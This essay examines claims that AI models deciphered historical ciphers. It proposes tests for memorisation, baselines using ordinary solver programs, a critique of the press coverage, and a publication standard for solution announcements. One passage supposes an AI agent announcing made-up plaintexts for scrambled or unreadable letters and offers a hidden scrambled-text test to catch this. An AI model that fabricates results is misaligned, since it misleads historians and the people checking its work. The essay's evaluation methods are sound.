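A small change to the Distich would expose a model that has only memorized the answer. The eleventh number in the first line is 70, which gives the K in "King". If a tester replaces it with 1, it points to the first word of the same petition, which begins with S, and the line reads "O God uphold sing Charls". A model that has counted the words should point out the odd letter, while one that returns "King" without comment has probably memorized the answer. This test doesn't catch a model that has memorized the rule, so the tester also needs a test with a different rule and a different book.

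### New ciphers and archival ones

Testers can avoid the problem by making new ciphers, such as imitation Enigma messages. They can make as many as they need and change one thing at a time, such as the length of the text or the number of signs. A useful test requires 25 or more comparable results for each model, and this is the only practical way to get them.

Newly encrypted text can still be familiar to the models being tested. ChatGPT and Claude wrote many of the texts that Maskey and colleagues encrypted, so models from the same families were partly tested on text in their own style. The texts also included common English quotations and Shakespeare. Maskey and colleagues thought that language models had not been trained on their Shakespeare texts, but the models very probably had been. A model that decrypts "to be or not" can then complete the passage largely from memory.

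Making ciphers can also introduce accidental weaknesses. When Fluri and colleagues weakened their schemes, the changes sometimes created a flaw unrelated to the original design. Each model got eight or nine of its successes by exploiting such flaws. An imitation of an old diplomatic letter could have the same problem. A program that assigns the numbers 10 to 99 at random and never makes a mistake produces a different text from a clerk who preferred some numbers, forgot others and spelled the same name three ways.

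Archival ciphers test much more of the work of decipherment than benchmarks do. The model has to find a usable image, separate the signs, guess the language and decide whether a strange passage is a code word or a mistake. It may also have to work out which of a hundred unread letters it has a chance of reading. Astra had to do many of these things for the letter to Marmont, and a benchmark that supplied a clean row of numbers would not have tested them. But each archival cipher is different, nobody knows how hard it is before someone solves it, and publishing the solution spoils it as a test for later models.

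Some archival letters would combine the advantages of both. Archives hold enciphered letters with an old decipherment in the margin or on a separate sheet. If nobody has put the decipherment online, a tester can photograph the ciphertext and keep the decipherment private. Thirty such letters would make a better test than any cipher solved in 2026. The archive would have to delay publishing them, which is a real drawback for historians.

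### Ordinary programs as a baseline

Comparing two AI models doesn't show whether the task needs an AI model. CryptoCrack, a free program, solves over 60 types of classical cipher, often without any known plaintext or key length, and has data files for English and 14 other languages. Testers should run a program like this on every cipher they give to a model.

The results from 2025 look different when compared with what ordinary software can do. Morse code, the Bacon cipher and the reversed alphabet have only one possible key, and a Caesar cipher has 26. Maskey and colleagues classed RSA, a modern method, as hard, but they used the number 3233, which is easy to factor into 53 × 61. A short program could decrypt all of these. Neither a model nor a program could be expected to break AES with a random 128-bit key. A perfect score on everything except AES would be a great improvement for a language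 model, but much less impressive by the standards of ordinary software.

The German message of November 1918 needs an even simpler baseline, a program that tries every known key. If the list of known keys that prinz mentions had 100 entries, trying them all on 15 unsolved messages would take 1,500 decipherments, which a program could do in a few seconds at most. Astra's solution used a known key, so the program would probably have found it without AI, though somebody would have had to think of running it.

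The postcards are different because a conventional solver can't read handwriting. Antal, Pavuk and Zajac write that a simple substitution solver would solve the vast majority of them once someone has copied out the signs. GPT-5.2 copied most of the signs on the pigpen postcard correctly but failed to find the unusual key. A conventional solver can treat pigpen with an unknown key as a simple substitution, so the best system for such a card would probably have used GPT-5.2 to copy the signs and a conventional program to find the key.

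Another paper in the same proceedings describes CrypLLM, a tool that could help test such combinations. It is a chat assistant inside CrypTool 2, a free program for learning about ciphers. CrypLLM can connect and adjust the program's components, and the user can change the language model behind it, so a tester could give several models the same tools and see which uses them best. Its developers list evaluation as future work.

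Researchers are also training small neural networks for old ciphers. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) tests whether such networks can learn to decipher homophonic ciphers that share a set of keys, without a separate language model to correct the output. These networks could be a good baseline for an archive with many letters in related keys, but probably not for a single letter with its own key.

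The letter to Marmont would be a good place to try a conventional baseline. Someone could run AZdecrypt on Astra's transcription of the 1,300 signs with French letter statistics, once with the 33 letter values that Daniel Tant had published and once without. If the program recovers most of the text, Astra's main contributions were the transcription and the signs that stand for whole words. If it produces nonsense, Astra also did better than good existing software at finding the key.

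The Distich has no ready-made baseline, because a standard solver wouldn't use a different petition for each number. A programmer could write a solver that takes any book and tries a few hundred ways of counting, by page, paragraph, line or word. The Distich would no longer be a fair test of it, because the programmer would already know that Urquhart counted by petition. But a researcher could run the solver and several AI models on unsolved book ciphers, giving each the same books and the same amount of time.

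## How the press reported the solutions

Most people who know about the Distich or the Enigma message probably learned about them from the news. The reports generally got the plaintexts right, and some gave enough detail for readers to check them. The reports were less reliable about how the models found the solutions and what this showed about the models' abilities.

### From a blog post to Wikipedia

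The Distich story began with Jaff's post for Vals AI on 31 August. Several reports cite Vals AI directly, including RT en Español's *Nuevo modelo de la IA descifra en 44 minutos un código* (2026), Балакирев's article for Vesti, and *Le nouveau modèle d'IA Claude Fable 5.1 a déchiffré en 44 minutes* on the French site Developpez.com.

Other outlets reported the solution second-hand. Blanco's *Claude Fable 5.1 resolvió un cifrado de 1653 en 44 minutos* (2026), a post on a web hosting company's blog, relied mainly on the technology news site The Decoder. InternetUA's *Модель Claude Fable 5.1 за 44 хвилини розгадала шифр* (2026) names the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN as its source, and its text credits The Chosun Daily, the English edition of a South Korean newspaper. It mentions Vals AI only in a picture credit, so a reader wouldn't learn that this evaluation company had run the model.

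Wikipedia also used the Chosun report, and according to a commenter on Schneier on Security, an editor there was unhappy that the claim of a solution relied on it. The unsourced passage about the British Library copy was on Wikipedia too. A footnote in Jaff's post gives the edition and page numbers of the text that contains the cipher, which would have cleared up part of the confusion.

A report further from the source isn't always worse. Blanco points out that there was no public evidence that anyone had repeated the result on other puzzles. RT en Español cites Vals AI directly but doesn't mention this.

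### What changed in the Distich story

This is how some of the statements in Jaff's post changed:

| In the post | In the news | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model "appears to have actually solved it" | RT en Español: it "solved" the cipher | Very little, since the solution is right |
| No other frontier model that Jaff tried produced a verified solution | Blanco's summary for search engines: "no other model could" | A lot, because an informal trial becomes a limit on every other model |
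| The second cipher has nine unread letters and 44 inexact counts | RT en Español and InternetUA leave out the second cipher | It hides a larger success as well as its weak points |
| The run used 176,000 tokens | *Le nouveau modèle d'IA*: 174,000 | Hardly at all |
| Jaff asked for the Distich, or for any suitable unsolved cipher | Blanco and Балакирев: the model chose | Somewhat, because the post gives both versions |

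The press didn't invent the word "solved". Jaff's own headline has "Solves", and only his first paragraph is more cautious.

The statement about other models changed much more. Jaff thought that other models might also solve the Distich, but Blanco has a section on why they failed. It attributes Fable's success to methodical persistence and quotes Vals AI as saying that Fable succeeded "not through better cryptanalysis" but through systematic trial and error.

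That sentence isn't in the post, though it may be a translation of The Decoder's summary. Jaff did praise the model's persistence, but he also wrote that it noticed the clue "almost immediately", which doesn't fit well with long trial and error. Blanco's readers therefore get a quoted explanation for a difference between models that nobody had measured.

Blanco also calls Fable 5.1 Anthropic's compact model. RT en Español is much closer in calling it the new version of the company's most advanced model. A reader who believed Blanco could conclude that even a small, cheap model can solve ciphers like this, and that large ones must be far better.

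The reports also differ in how easily a reader can check the solution. RT en Español prints all 64 numbers and explains the rule. InternetUA gives an example in which the first number is 8 and the second is 66. In the Distich these are the eighth and ninth numbers, so a reader who takes the example literally will look in the wrong petitions.

### Ten hours or two days

The reports on the Enigma message MVUEH disagree about how long the work took and who did it. On 17 September, IT之家 reported that a Bloomberg developer claimed to have broken the message with the help of GPT-6 Astra, which had spent about ten hours on it. The next day, the headline of Life.ru's *ИИ за 10 часов взломал немецкий шифр «Энигмы»* (2026) credited the AI with breaking the cipher, but the line below it said only that Astra had helped.

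On 23 September, Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) gave the time as two days and said the model had chosen its target "tout seul" ("all by itself"). Three days later, Tyson's headline included "in two days" and "autonomous AI".

The earlier and later reports probably drew on different primary sources. IT之家 cites a detailed case study, probably Leffer's account, which says "we" recovered the message. Tyson's summary mentions "Python and C++ software for an Enigma simulator", a phrase that also appears in Weierud's account, which says Astra worked "entirely on its own".

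Both times may be right. Astra could easily have finished on the second day if it ran for ten hours in total, with pauses while Leffer slept or went to work. The ten hours would then be the better guide to the cost of the run, and the two days would be how long Leffer waited for an answer.

The word "autonomous" can mislead readers when a report says little about the earlier work behind the run. Schneier quoted a long passage from Weierud, so his readers saw the phrase "entirely on its own" in the same paragraph as the solved message SIPVX.

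The reports differ on other numbers. IT之家 said the message was 83 years old, although 1941 was 85 years before the break. Actu Alt Plus reported that twelve messages were still unbroken. Four days later, Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) put the number at seven.

The count of twelve remaining messages matches the list by Sullivan and colleagues, which had fourteen unbroken messages from 1941 at the end of July, before AI helped to break two of them. Leaving out the three that belong to a separate challenge gives nine, not Begeek's seven. Begeek may have known of further solutions or counted differently. It states its figure less firmly in its summary than in the line under its headline, because the summary uses the conditional ("il ne resterait plus que sept"), which French journalists use for unconfirmed information.

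When few messages remain unsolved, readers can also get the impression that AI broke most of the others. Crypto Cellar Research reports that codebreakers had read almost all of the 1941 messages in its collection and all of those from 1945. Sullivan and colleagues number the messages of June and July 1941 up to at least 285, and only ten of these were unbroken before September. If the numbering has no gaps, people had already read more than 95 percent of them. The two solutions in September were still impressive, because those messages were among the few that earlier codebreakers had failed to read.

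Kurfürst's headline announces that cryptologists are "in shock". Weierud did call the way Astra broke the message astonishing, but he is one cryptologist.

### Centuries and minutes

Many headlines put a very long time next to a very short one, such as 373 years and 44 minutes. The long time is the age of the text, which is a poor measure of difficulty. InternetUA reports the Distich's 373 years as time researchers had spent trying and failing to solve it. RT en Español dates the attempts from the end of the nineteenth century, which fits the public challenge of 1899 much better. Tyson's headline gives the Enigma message's age but adds that the message had been online only since 2005.

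The short time is also a poor measure of ability, partly because it leaves out failures. Suppose one model solves a tenth of the ciphers it tries and takes 44 minutes for each success, while another solves half of them but takes three hours. Both give up after four hours if they haven't found a solution. If a model's success rate is p, it has on average (1 − p)/p failures for each success. The total time per solution is then

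- 9 × 4 hours + 44 minutes = 36 hours 44 minutes for the first model
- 1 × 4 hours + 3 hours = 7 hours for the second

The second model is the better codebreaker, but the first would produce the more impressive headline.

The comparison with human codebreakers is even less useful. The 64 numbers of the Distich add up to 1,073, so someone who knows the rule has to count 1,073 words, which takes about nine minutes at two words per second, plus time to turn the pages. Anyone who had thought of the rule in 1899 could have finished faster than Fable 5.1 did. People lacked the idea for a long time, but a headline about minutes and centuries doesn't show how many of them had spent even an hour looking for it in the right book.

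Speed matters because a fast model can go through a long list of neglected letters. But the value depends on how many letters it reads at an acceptable cost, which a single fast run doesn't show.

### Whether Bitcoin is next

The solutions to old ciphers are little evidence that AI can break the encryption protecting Bitcoin or bank accounts, because modern encryption doesn't have the weaknesses that made those solutions possible. Stories about AI breaking ciphers can easily leave readers wondering whether it can.

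The key to the Distich was in the same book as the cipher. Enigma had a secret daily key, but a correct guess at part of a message, called a crib, made the search for it short. Designers of modern ciphers assume that an attacker knows the method and has plenty of matching plaintext and ciphertext, so a crib shouldn't help.

The smallest version of AES, a modern cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested a trillion keys per second could try all of Enigma's daily keys in about five years, but it would need about 10¹⁹ years for AES.

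The swap-and-score method that works on many old ciphers also fails on AES. A simple substitution key with 20 of 26 letters correct produces partly readable text, so a program can detect that it is getting closer, but an AES key with 127 of 128 bits correct produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does.

Bitcoin also differs from a secret letter in that its transactions are public. A digital signature that only the owner of a private key can produce protects the money. A thief would need to calculate that key from public information, and knowing seventeenth-century spelling or German radio signatures would not help.

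In separate work in 2026, AI models did find weaknesses in modern cryptography. Besides the attack on a weakened version of AES, Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic, neither result affected any system in use at the time.

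These results are much better evidence about the future of modern encryption than the Distich is. People who want to know whether their money is safe can learn more from research on the methods that protect it.

### Who gains from an announcement

Jaff's post appeared on the website of a company that tests AI models, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public. Such a company benefits when people notice its tests, and it needs model makers to give it early access. There is no sign that these interests affected the result. The post includes several statements that make the story less impressive, including the doubt about other models and the list of problems with the Octastich. The news reports left out some of these statements and so were more flattering to the model than the company's own account.

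Individuals also have something to gain. Leffer and Church each became known for a solution they got in hours or days, and a careful report of ten failures would probably have brought them less attention. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and a solved cipher is an advertisement that anyone can understand. InternetUA's article ends with news of the release of two new Anthropic models. Publishers can have an interest too. Blanco's article on the hosting company's blog links to the company's guides to Claude.

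This is a reason to be more careful with statements about how a model found a plaintext, since the people who benefit from those statements usually hold the only complete log. It doesn't make the plaintext itself less likely to be correct.

### What a news reader could get wrong

Someone who read only these reports could easily believe that only Fable 5.1 was able to solve the Distich. A historian with an undeciphered letter might then pay for that model when a cheaper one would do just as well, or give up if Fable 5.1 failed. The reader could also conclude that models now solve most of the ciphers people give them, because the press rarely reports failed attempts.

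Some reports could also lead readers to underestimate the models. Reports that leave out the Octastich mention only the 64 letters the model recovered, although it also recovered most of a much longer poem. Readers who learn that the rule for the Distich was simple may dismiss all the solutions, although some, such as that of the letter to Marmont, required far more work.

Láng suggests classifying ciphers by how well people can confirm a solution, partly to help readers deal with a "flood of sensational new cipher-breaking claims" in the popular media. This would be a good first step with any news report, and it doesn't require an opinion about AI. A reader can look for the rule and the book in a claimed solution of the Distich, but the Zodiac killer's thirteen characters fit too many possible names for even a perfect explanation of the method to confirm one.

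AFP's October report on the solutions was better than most. It named Tomokiyo as the person who had verified the solution to the Marmont letter and included his warning about the ciphers that remain unsolved. It also quoted Church on why such letters go unread, which gave readers a reason to doubt that people had been trying to solve this one for 217 years.

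## What an announcement should publish and how to check it

Even when a news report names the person who checked a solution, other people can repeat the check only if the solver publishes the material for it. By November 2026 internet users had presented hundreds of historical texts as deciphered with AI. Tolerance.ca's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l'IA* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Cécile Pierrot and the historian Camille Desenclos asked in an article whether this was a revolution or a mirage. According to LaLIST's notice of the same article (2026), plausible solutions are now so quick and easy to get that people can't seriously validate them all.

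Suppose 300 solutions arrive in a month and an expert needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks. If every solver supplies a program meant to reproduce the plaintext, and each program takes five minutes to run, the expert can find the solutions that fail this first check in 25 hours.

It therefore makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

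| What to publish or do | Claim it supports | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext, with its source and images | Solution | Whether the solver copied the text correctly |
| Method, key and a script that applies them | Solution | Whether the key produces this plaintext at all |
| List of exceptions | Solution | How many letters the solver changed |
| The same search on scrambled ciphertext | Solution | How easily the search finds false plaintexts |
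| Independent confirmation | Solution | Whether names and rare code words are right |
| Dated search for earlier solutions | Capability, and the claim to be first | Whether the model could have copied the answer |
| Exact prompt and any saved notes | Capability | What hints the model had |
| Model version, date and effort setting | Capability | Which system did the work |
| Tools and web access | Capability | What the model could look up or compute |
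| Complete log | Capability | Where the decisive idea came from |
| All attempts, including failures | Capability | How often the model succeeds |
| Human hours and cost | Capability | How much work the person did, and whether others can afford it |
| Re-run | Capability | Whether the success was luck |
| Comparison with other models and ordinary programs | Capability | Whether the task needed this model, or any AI model |

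The first three checks take minutes if the solver has done the preparation. Testing scrambled text takes as much computing as the original search for each scrambled copy. Reading a long log can take a day. Only the last two checks require paying for new runs of a model.

### Reproducing the plaintext

The announcement should give the source's archive, shelfmark and page, because copies of the same book can differ, as the dispute over Urquhart's Distich showed. A reader can then compare a random sample of signs in the transcription with the image. If 60 signs all match, the reader can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent.

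The script should read the ciphertext and the key from separate files and print the plaintext. A reader can test it by changing one entry in the key. If the sign 42 stands for e and the reader changes it to x, every 42 should decrypt to x, and nothing else in the plaintext should change. If the plaintext stays the same, the script is printing a stored answer.

A script's exceptions can also hide a bad solution. Fifteen corrections in a ciphertext of 1,000 signs are easy to accept, especially if the image is blurred in those places. With 400 corrections, much of the plaintext comes from the solver. The announcement should therefore list each exception's position, the expected letter, the letter the key gives and the reason for the exception.

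*How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* meets most of these requirements. Readers can run the recovered settings in a browser and follow each letter through the machine. The page underlines the letters that are uncertain in the handwritten sources, describes the reading of the signature as "Waschbusch" as tentative, and notes that the spelling and punctuation are editorial.

It also invites readers to move the right-hand ring from F to G, which turns the German into gibberish. This is a good way to show how Enigma works, but it doesn't test the solution. Almost any key stops working when changed, including a false key that a solver has adjusted to produce a chosen text. The demonstration replays the solution without running the original search, as the page acknowledges, so it can't show how often such a search would produce a false solution.

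### The scrambled-text test

A solver can find that out by running the same search on a text that has no message. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the signs of the ciphertext. The shuffled copy has the same length and number of each sign, but not the order that carried the message.

The solver first lists every language and method the search may try, how often it may restart, and every correction it may make. The program then runs this search on the real text and on, say, 19 shuffled copies, and records the best score for each. If the real text contained no more of a message than the copies, it would come first only one time in 20. With 99 copies, it would come first one time in 100. A correct solution to a long text should also score far above every copy.

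The Zodiac killer's thirteen-character cipher would fail this test. A shuffled version contains the same characters, each repeated the same number of times, so a search like Baber's would probably find tens of thousands of names in it too.

The Enigma message MVUEH would pass the test, but part of the search would seem to succeed even on shuffled text. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ daily settings, and a wrong setting turns 14 given letters into the crib ROSENOWROSENOW about once in 25¹⁴, or 3.7 × 10¹⁹, cases. About four settings should therefore produce the crib at each of the 40 or so possible positions, or roughly 170 in all. None of them would turn the other 68 letters into German, so the test has to score those letters and ignore the crib.

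Shuffling isn't the right control for every cipher. For a book cipher, the solver can keep the numbers and use a different book. If a text's signs follow a strict pattern, shuffling destroys the pattern as well as the message, and the search may score badly on the shuffled copies for that reason alone. Reading the signs backwards is often a fairer control because it preserves more of the pattern.

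If an AI agent did the work, the tester should scramble the text without telling the agent, so that the test covers its judgement as well as its program. Suppose an agent gets ten real letters and ten scrambled ones, and announces plaintexts for six of the real letters and five of the scrambled ones. The five from scrambled letters are all false. If the agent also invents plaintexts for half of the real letters it can't read, it probably solved only two real letters and made up the other four plaintexts.

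The test can't detect a single wrong name in a long, otherwise correct letter. It also can't repeat a choice that the solver made by eye and forgot to write down, so the copies may get less help than the real text did. Having someone who doesn't know which text is real pick the best output reduces that advantage.

### Klee's account of the Farnese letter

Simon Klee's account of Cardinal Farnese's letter is a good model for publishing a solution. Farnese headed the office that handled the correspondence of his grandfather, Pope Paul III, and wrote the letter in April 1542 to Giovanni Poggio, the Pope's ambassador to Emperor Charles V. The letter begins in ordinary Italian, mentions the peace between the Emperor and France, and switches to digits in the middle of a line.

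Klee gives the archive reference, shows photographs of the pages and reproduces the whole ciphertext with its page and line breaks. The ciphertext has 6,577 digit positions. The digit is unreadable in 44 of them, and another 207 digits have a mark above them, usually a dot. All the published counts and searches use this transcription, which was already public, so readers can repeat them on the same text. Klee later checked the transcription against larger photographs.

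Some of the evidence for Klee's key comes from counts that anyone can make without the key. The digit after 73 is 4, 5, 6 or 8 in 93 percent of cases. In the key, 73 is *d*, 4 is *o* and 5 is *a*. The count fits the key because a vowel nearly always follows *d* in Italian.

Klee also reports the three designs that failed: one in which a single digit stood for several letters, one in which pairs of digits spelled syllables, and one in which vowels were pairs and consonants single digits. The design that worked gives each letter one code of one or two digits, and a papal key from 1546 has the same form. With this list, a reader can count the designs tried as free choices. Trying four designs adds only two bits, which is trivial for a text this long.

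Before calculating the letter statistics for the search, Klee changed the Italian training texts to match how a clerk of the time might have spelled. Klee replaced *v* with *u*, removed *h*, and made double letters single. The recovered text does have spellings such as *tute* for *tutte*.

That agreement is weakened by the search's preference for such spellings from the start. The search also left out the letter *h*, so it couldn't find a code for it. But readers can check both guesses in the ciphertext. The pair 80 seems to be the code for *t*, so 8080 should appear fairly often if the clerk wrote *tutte*. If the clerk wrote *che*, there should be an unexplained code between *c* and *e*.

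Klee separates two problems, finding the key and then "telling the writer's words from a plausible guess". The second problem remains even with a correct key, because the digits have no gaps. For example, splitting the 57 in *dopo* into 5 and 7 gives *doano*, which isn't an ordinary Italian word.

This ambiguity doesn't threaten the solution as a whole. A solver can cut 6,577 digits into single digits and pairs in about 1.618⁶⁵⁷⁷ ways, which amounts to about 4,600 bits of freedom. The key adds a few hundred bits at most. Even if every code had two digits, the letter would contain nearly 3,300 codes. At the English figure of 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, these would provide about 10,500 bits, less a little for nulls. That is far more than the cuts and the key combined, so a key that turns the whole letter into connected Italian is not an accident.

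The main risk is misreading single words, especially names. A scoring program gives common Italian higher scores, so it might turn an unfamiliar surname into an ordinary word. An announcement should therefore print the second-best reading wherever its score is close to the best. Klee is similarly careful with the date and leaves the day unread. The day is a Roman numeral that begins with X, but a flourish hides the rest, so it could be any day from the 10th to the 30th.

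With the published ciphertext, a reader can also run two strong tests. The first is to find the key from the first four pages of cipher and apply it unchanged to the rest. The second is to run the search on the digits in reverse order. Shuffling the digits would be too easy a control because it would destroy the alternation between groups of digits that Klee found. Both tests work the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the search program.

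### Confirmation and earlier solutions

The best confirmation of a reconstructed key is the original key. In *An early French digit cipher*, Desenclos and Lasry describe a 1592 letter from Henry IV of France to the Duke of Nevers that also consists mostly of digits without gaps. They deciphered it before they found the original cipher table in another manuscript in the French National Library.

Someone could try the same with the Farnese letter. In a 1906 book, the historian Aloys Meister printed a papal key headed "latest cipher with Poggio", which he dated to between 1538 and 1542. Klee reports that Lasry, Beáta Megyesi and Nils Kopal compared this key with another part of the same collection, without success, and thought that Farnese's letter used a different key. Anyone can compare Meister's key with Klee's in a few minutes. If they differ, the next step would be to look for another letter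 in the same cipher.

When someone else has checked a solution, their own statement is better evidence than the solver's report of it. In *Il déchiffre une lettre de 217 ans adressée à un général*, Imperatrice (2026) cites Church for the claim that a specialist had confirmed the solution of the letter to Marmont. Tomokiyo's updated list is stronger evidence because it comes from the specialist. The checker should also describe what they did, since reading the plaintext for fluency is very different from applying the key to every sign.

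Klee lists where and when he looked for earlier solutions, which makes his search easy to follow. A 1912 collection of ambassadors' reports cites the volume that contains Farnese's letter but doesn't print the letter. Lasry set the text as a public challenge in July 2019, and in 2020 he and his colleagues still listed it as unsolved. On 16 September 2026, the day Klee published, the challenge page showed no solutions. The Enigma page likewise dates its check of the Crypto Cellar list to 14 September. Without such dates, a reader can't tell whether a solution that appeared in the same week came first.

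A ciphertext recently uploaded to a database can look like a new discovery even if scholars have already studied it. In May 2026, Cryptiana's *Yet More Ciphers from Emperor Charles V's Time* reported that the DECODE database had added many ciphertexts from the Emperor's reign. Tomokiyo or other scholars had already studied most of them. Only three were new to Tomokiyo, and the database already marked one of those as decrypted.

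### How to read a log

Every solution depends on a decisive idea, such as the link between the Distich's 32 numbers per line and Urquhart's 32 petitions, or the guess that MVUEH contained ROSENOW. Logs of long runs can fill hundreds of pages, but a reader checking for human help can find where this idea first appears and read backwards from there.

The idea may come from the user, a page the model had just opened, notes saved in an earlier session, or the model's own reasoning and experiments. The model had a hint if a user wrote "have you looked at the petitions?" two steps earlier, but it probably made the connection itself if it had just printed a count of the petitions. A second search, for a distinctive phrase from the plaintext, shows whether the phrase appeared on a web page before the model's program produced it.

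This works only with the whole log. An extract that starts with the decisive idea leaves out what led to it, which is the most important part, and a summary by the model does too. For the same reason, the announcement should include the saved notes and files with the log.

A log of one run can't show how many other runs there were, so solvers need to list those too, including runs they stopped early and runs on other ciphers. They can make the list more credible by posting the planned ciphers, number of attempts and budget before they start, because readers can then see if a result is missing.

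Solvers rarely record how many hours people spent on a solution, though this is easy to do. The total should include time spent choosing the cipher, finding images, correcting the transcription and checking the result. The header of the Farnese letter's transcription lists who made it, the date and about six and a half hours of work on eight pages. An AI announcement with a line like that would be much more informative than one that gives only the model's running time.

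A solver can also estimate what the task would have required without AI. In a comment under Schneier's *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI* (2026), a reader quotes Church's write-up: "A patient specialist could have done this in 1970". That statement makes the achievement sound smaller, but it would have prevented several bad headlines.

If the log supports the claim, the last step is to repeat the run under the same conditions, without giving the model access to the published solution. A few repeats can show whether the success was a rare accident. Comparing models takes about 25 runs of each, even when the difference between them is large.

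### What codebreakers and AI testers already publish

Articles in *Cryptologia* and papers at HistoCrypt, the annual conference on historical cryptology, usually cover the first half of this procedure by identifying the document and explaining the key. A solver whose text is already in the DECODE database can cite the record and list any changes instead of publishing everything again.

However, peer review can't keep up with the current number of solutions. *Proceedings of Histocrypt 2026* (2026) contains 27 papers, 69 percent of those submitted, so the reviewers had about 39 to read, and only some of these concerned unsolved texts. A journal or conference can examine the most important solutions, but most of the hundreds posted online will never get a reviewer.

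People who test AI models give every model a fixed budget, repeat the runs and score the answers with a program, as in CryptanalysisBench. Some also compare a model's write-up with the transcript, as Epoch AI did.

But these testers usually know the correct answers or have a program that can check them, so they don't need to prove that a document is authentic or that a plaintext is the right one. Historical cryptologists have rarely needed to report how many times a solver tried, because a person's failed attempts don't make a correct decipherment less impressive. An announcement that an AI model has solved an old cipher needs to report the number of attempts and give evidence that the document is authentic and the plaintext is correct.

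In their work on encrypted postcards, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) named their models, linked to many of the conversations, and tested transcription separately from decipherment, so a reader can see whether a model misread the card or failed to break the cipher. A solver who uses a chatbot can do the same with very little work.

### Objections to disclosure

Logs may contain private or commercially sensitive material, such as the user's email, other files the agent read on the computer, or details of a company's internal tools. This is a good reason to remove passages from a log, but rarely to withhold all of it. The solver can replace each removed passage with a note of its length and subject, for example "40 lines, list of unrelated files". The user's messages about the cipher should stay, because hints are most likely to be there.

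If the solver would have to remove too much of the log before publishing it, an outside expert can read the full version and publish a statement. Weierud's partial access to the Enigma logs helped in this way, though it left questions that only the complete set could answer. The solver can also publish a hash of the log, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one letter would change the hash, so anyone who sees the log later can confirm that nobody has edited it since the hash was made. A hash can't show that the log was complete or genuine at that time.

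The second objection is that hobbyists work for pleasure and don't owe anyone a formal report. Codebreakers customarily expect very little of them. When Cryptiana described the unsolved letter from Armstrong to Madison, it only asked anyone who solved it to write to Tomokiyo or to the editor of Madison's papers.

I think this objection is right about the capability claim but wrong about the solution. A hobbyist who writes "I read this letter with the help of GPT-6 Astra" has made no claim about how well the model works alone, and doesn't need to publish a log. If the hobbyist writes "the model solved it without help", readers can reasonably ask for evidence. In both cases the hobbyist should still publish the ciphertext and key, because without them a volunteer has to redo the work. A night of computing can easily produce 20 plaintexts, and it isn't fair to leave somebody else a day of checking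 for each.

Re-running a closed model is useful even though nobody can repeat the original run exactly, because a re-run measures how often the model succeeds. Answers are expected to vary between runs, even with the same version. The company may also change the model or, more seriously, withdraw it, which is a reason to repeat the run early and save the log. With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, a tester can keep the exact version for as long as needed.

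Publishing everything puts the answer into the training data of future models, so the cipher can no longer be used to test them. A log is worse than a plaintext because it also shows how to reach the solution. But the plaintext will become public anyway because historians want to read the letters, and preserving a test question is a poor reason to keep a diplomatic letter secret.

As a reasonable compromise, the solver can publish the plaintext, key, script and a hash of the log immediately, then release the log itself after a few months, when others have had time to repeat the run offline.

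### A minimum for hobbyists and a standard for companies

A hobbyist's announcement should let a stranger check the plaintext and shouldn't claim more about the model than the evidence supports. For that, it needs:

- the document's archive reference and a link to an image
- the transcription, with uncertain signs marked
- the key, the rule for using it and every exception
- the plaintext as the key produces it, separate from any corrected version or translation
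- the places searched for an earlier solution, with the date
- the model's name, what the person told it and roughly how many attempts failed

Most of this already exists by the time someone has a solution. For the imaginary merchant's letter of 1794, the last four items could be as short as this:

> Each number stands for the first letter of the word at that position in the 1793 almanac, counting from page 1. Numbers 41 and 207 are off by one word. This rule produces exactly the French text below, and my translation comes after it. On 9 October I searched the museum's catalogue and the local history journal, and found the first two lines printed in a 1911 issue of the journal. The model's first three runs failed. Before the fourth, I told it that the merchant had owned this almanac, and during that run it opened the 1911 issue.

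A reader would learn from this that the solution is easy to check and that the model had two important pieces of help, and so could avoid a false conclusion without seeing the log.

A company that uses a cipher to show what its model can do should meet a higher standard than a hobbyist, because it has more money, controls the model or has early access to it, and gains from the publicity. The same applies to a company that sells tests of other companies' models. Both should publish everything on the hobbyist's list, plus a script, the results on scrambled text, the exact prompt, all starting files, the model version and settings, the tools, and the total cost.

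An outsider should choose the ciphers, or at least see the list before the first run. The company should then report every run on every cipher on the list and give an outside expert the complete logs, even if the public version has gaps. Before the announcement, while the answer is not yet online, it should repeat the successful run at least ten times, starting each time from an empty memory. If it says other models failed, it should name them, give each the same prompt, budget and number of runs, and include an ordinary solver in the comparison.

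Jaff's post about the Distich meets much of the minimum for hobbyists, since it gives the numbers, the rule, the edition and a description of the prompt. It falls short of the standard for companies because it lacks the exact prompt, the log, the number of attempts and a controlled comparison. Vals AI could still publish the first three if it kept the records.
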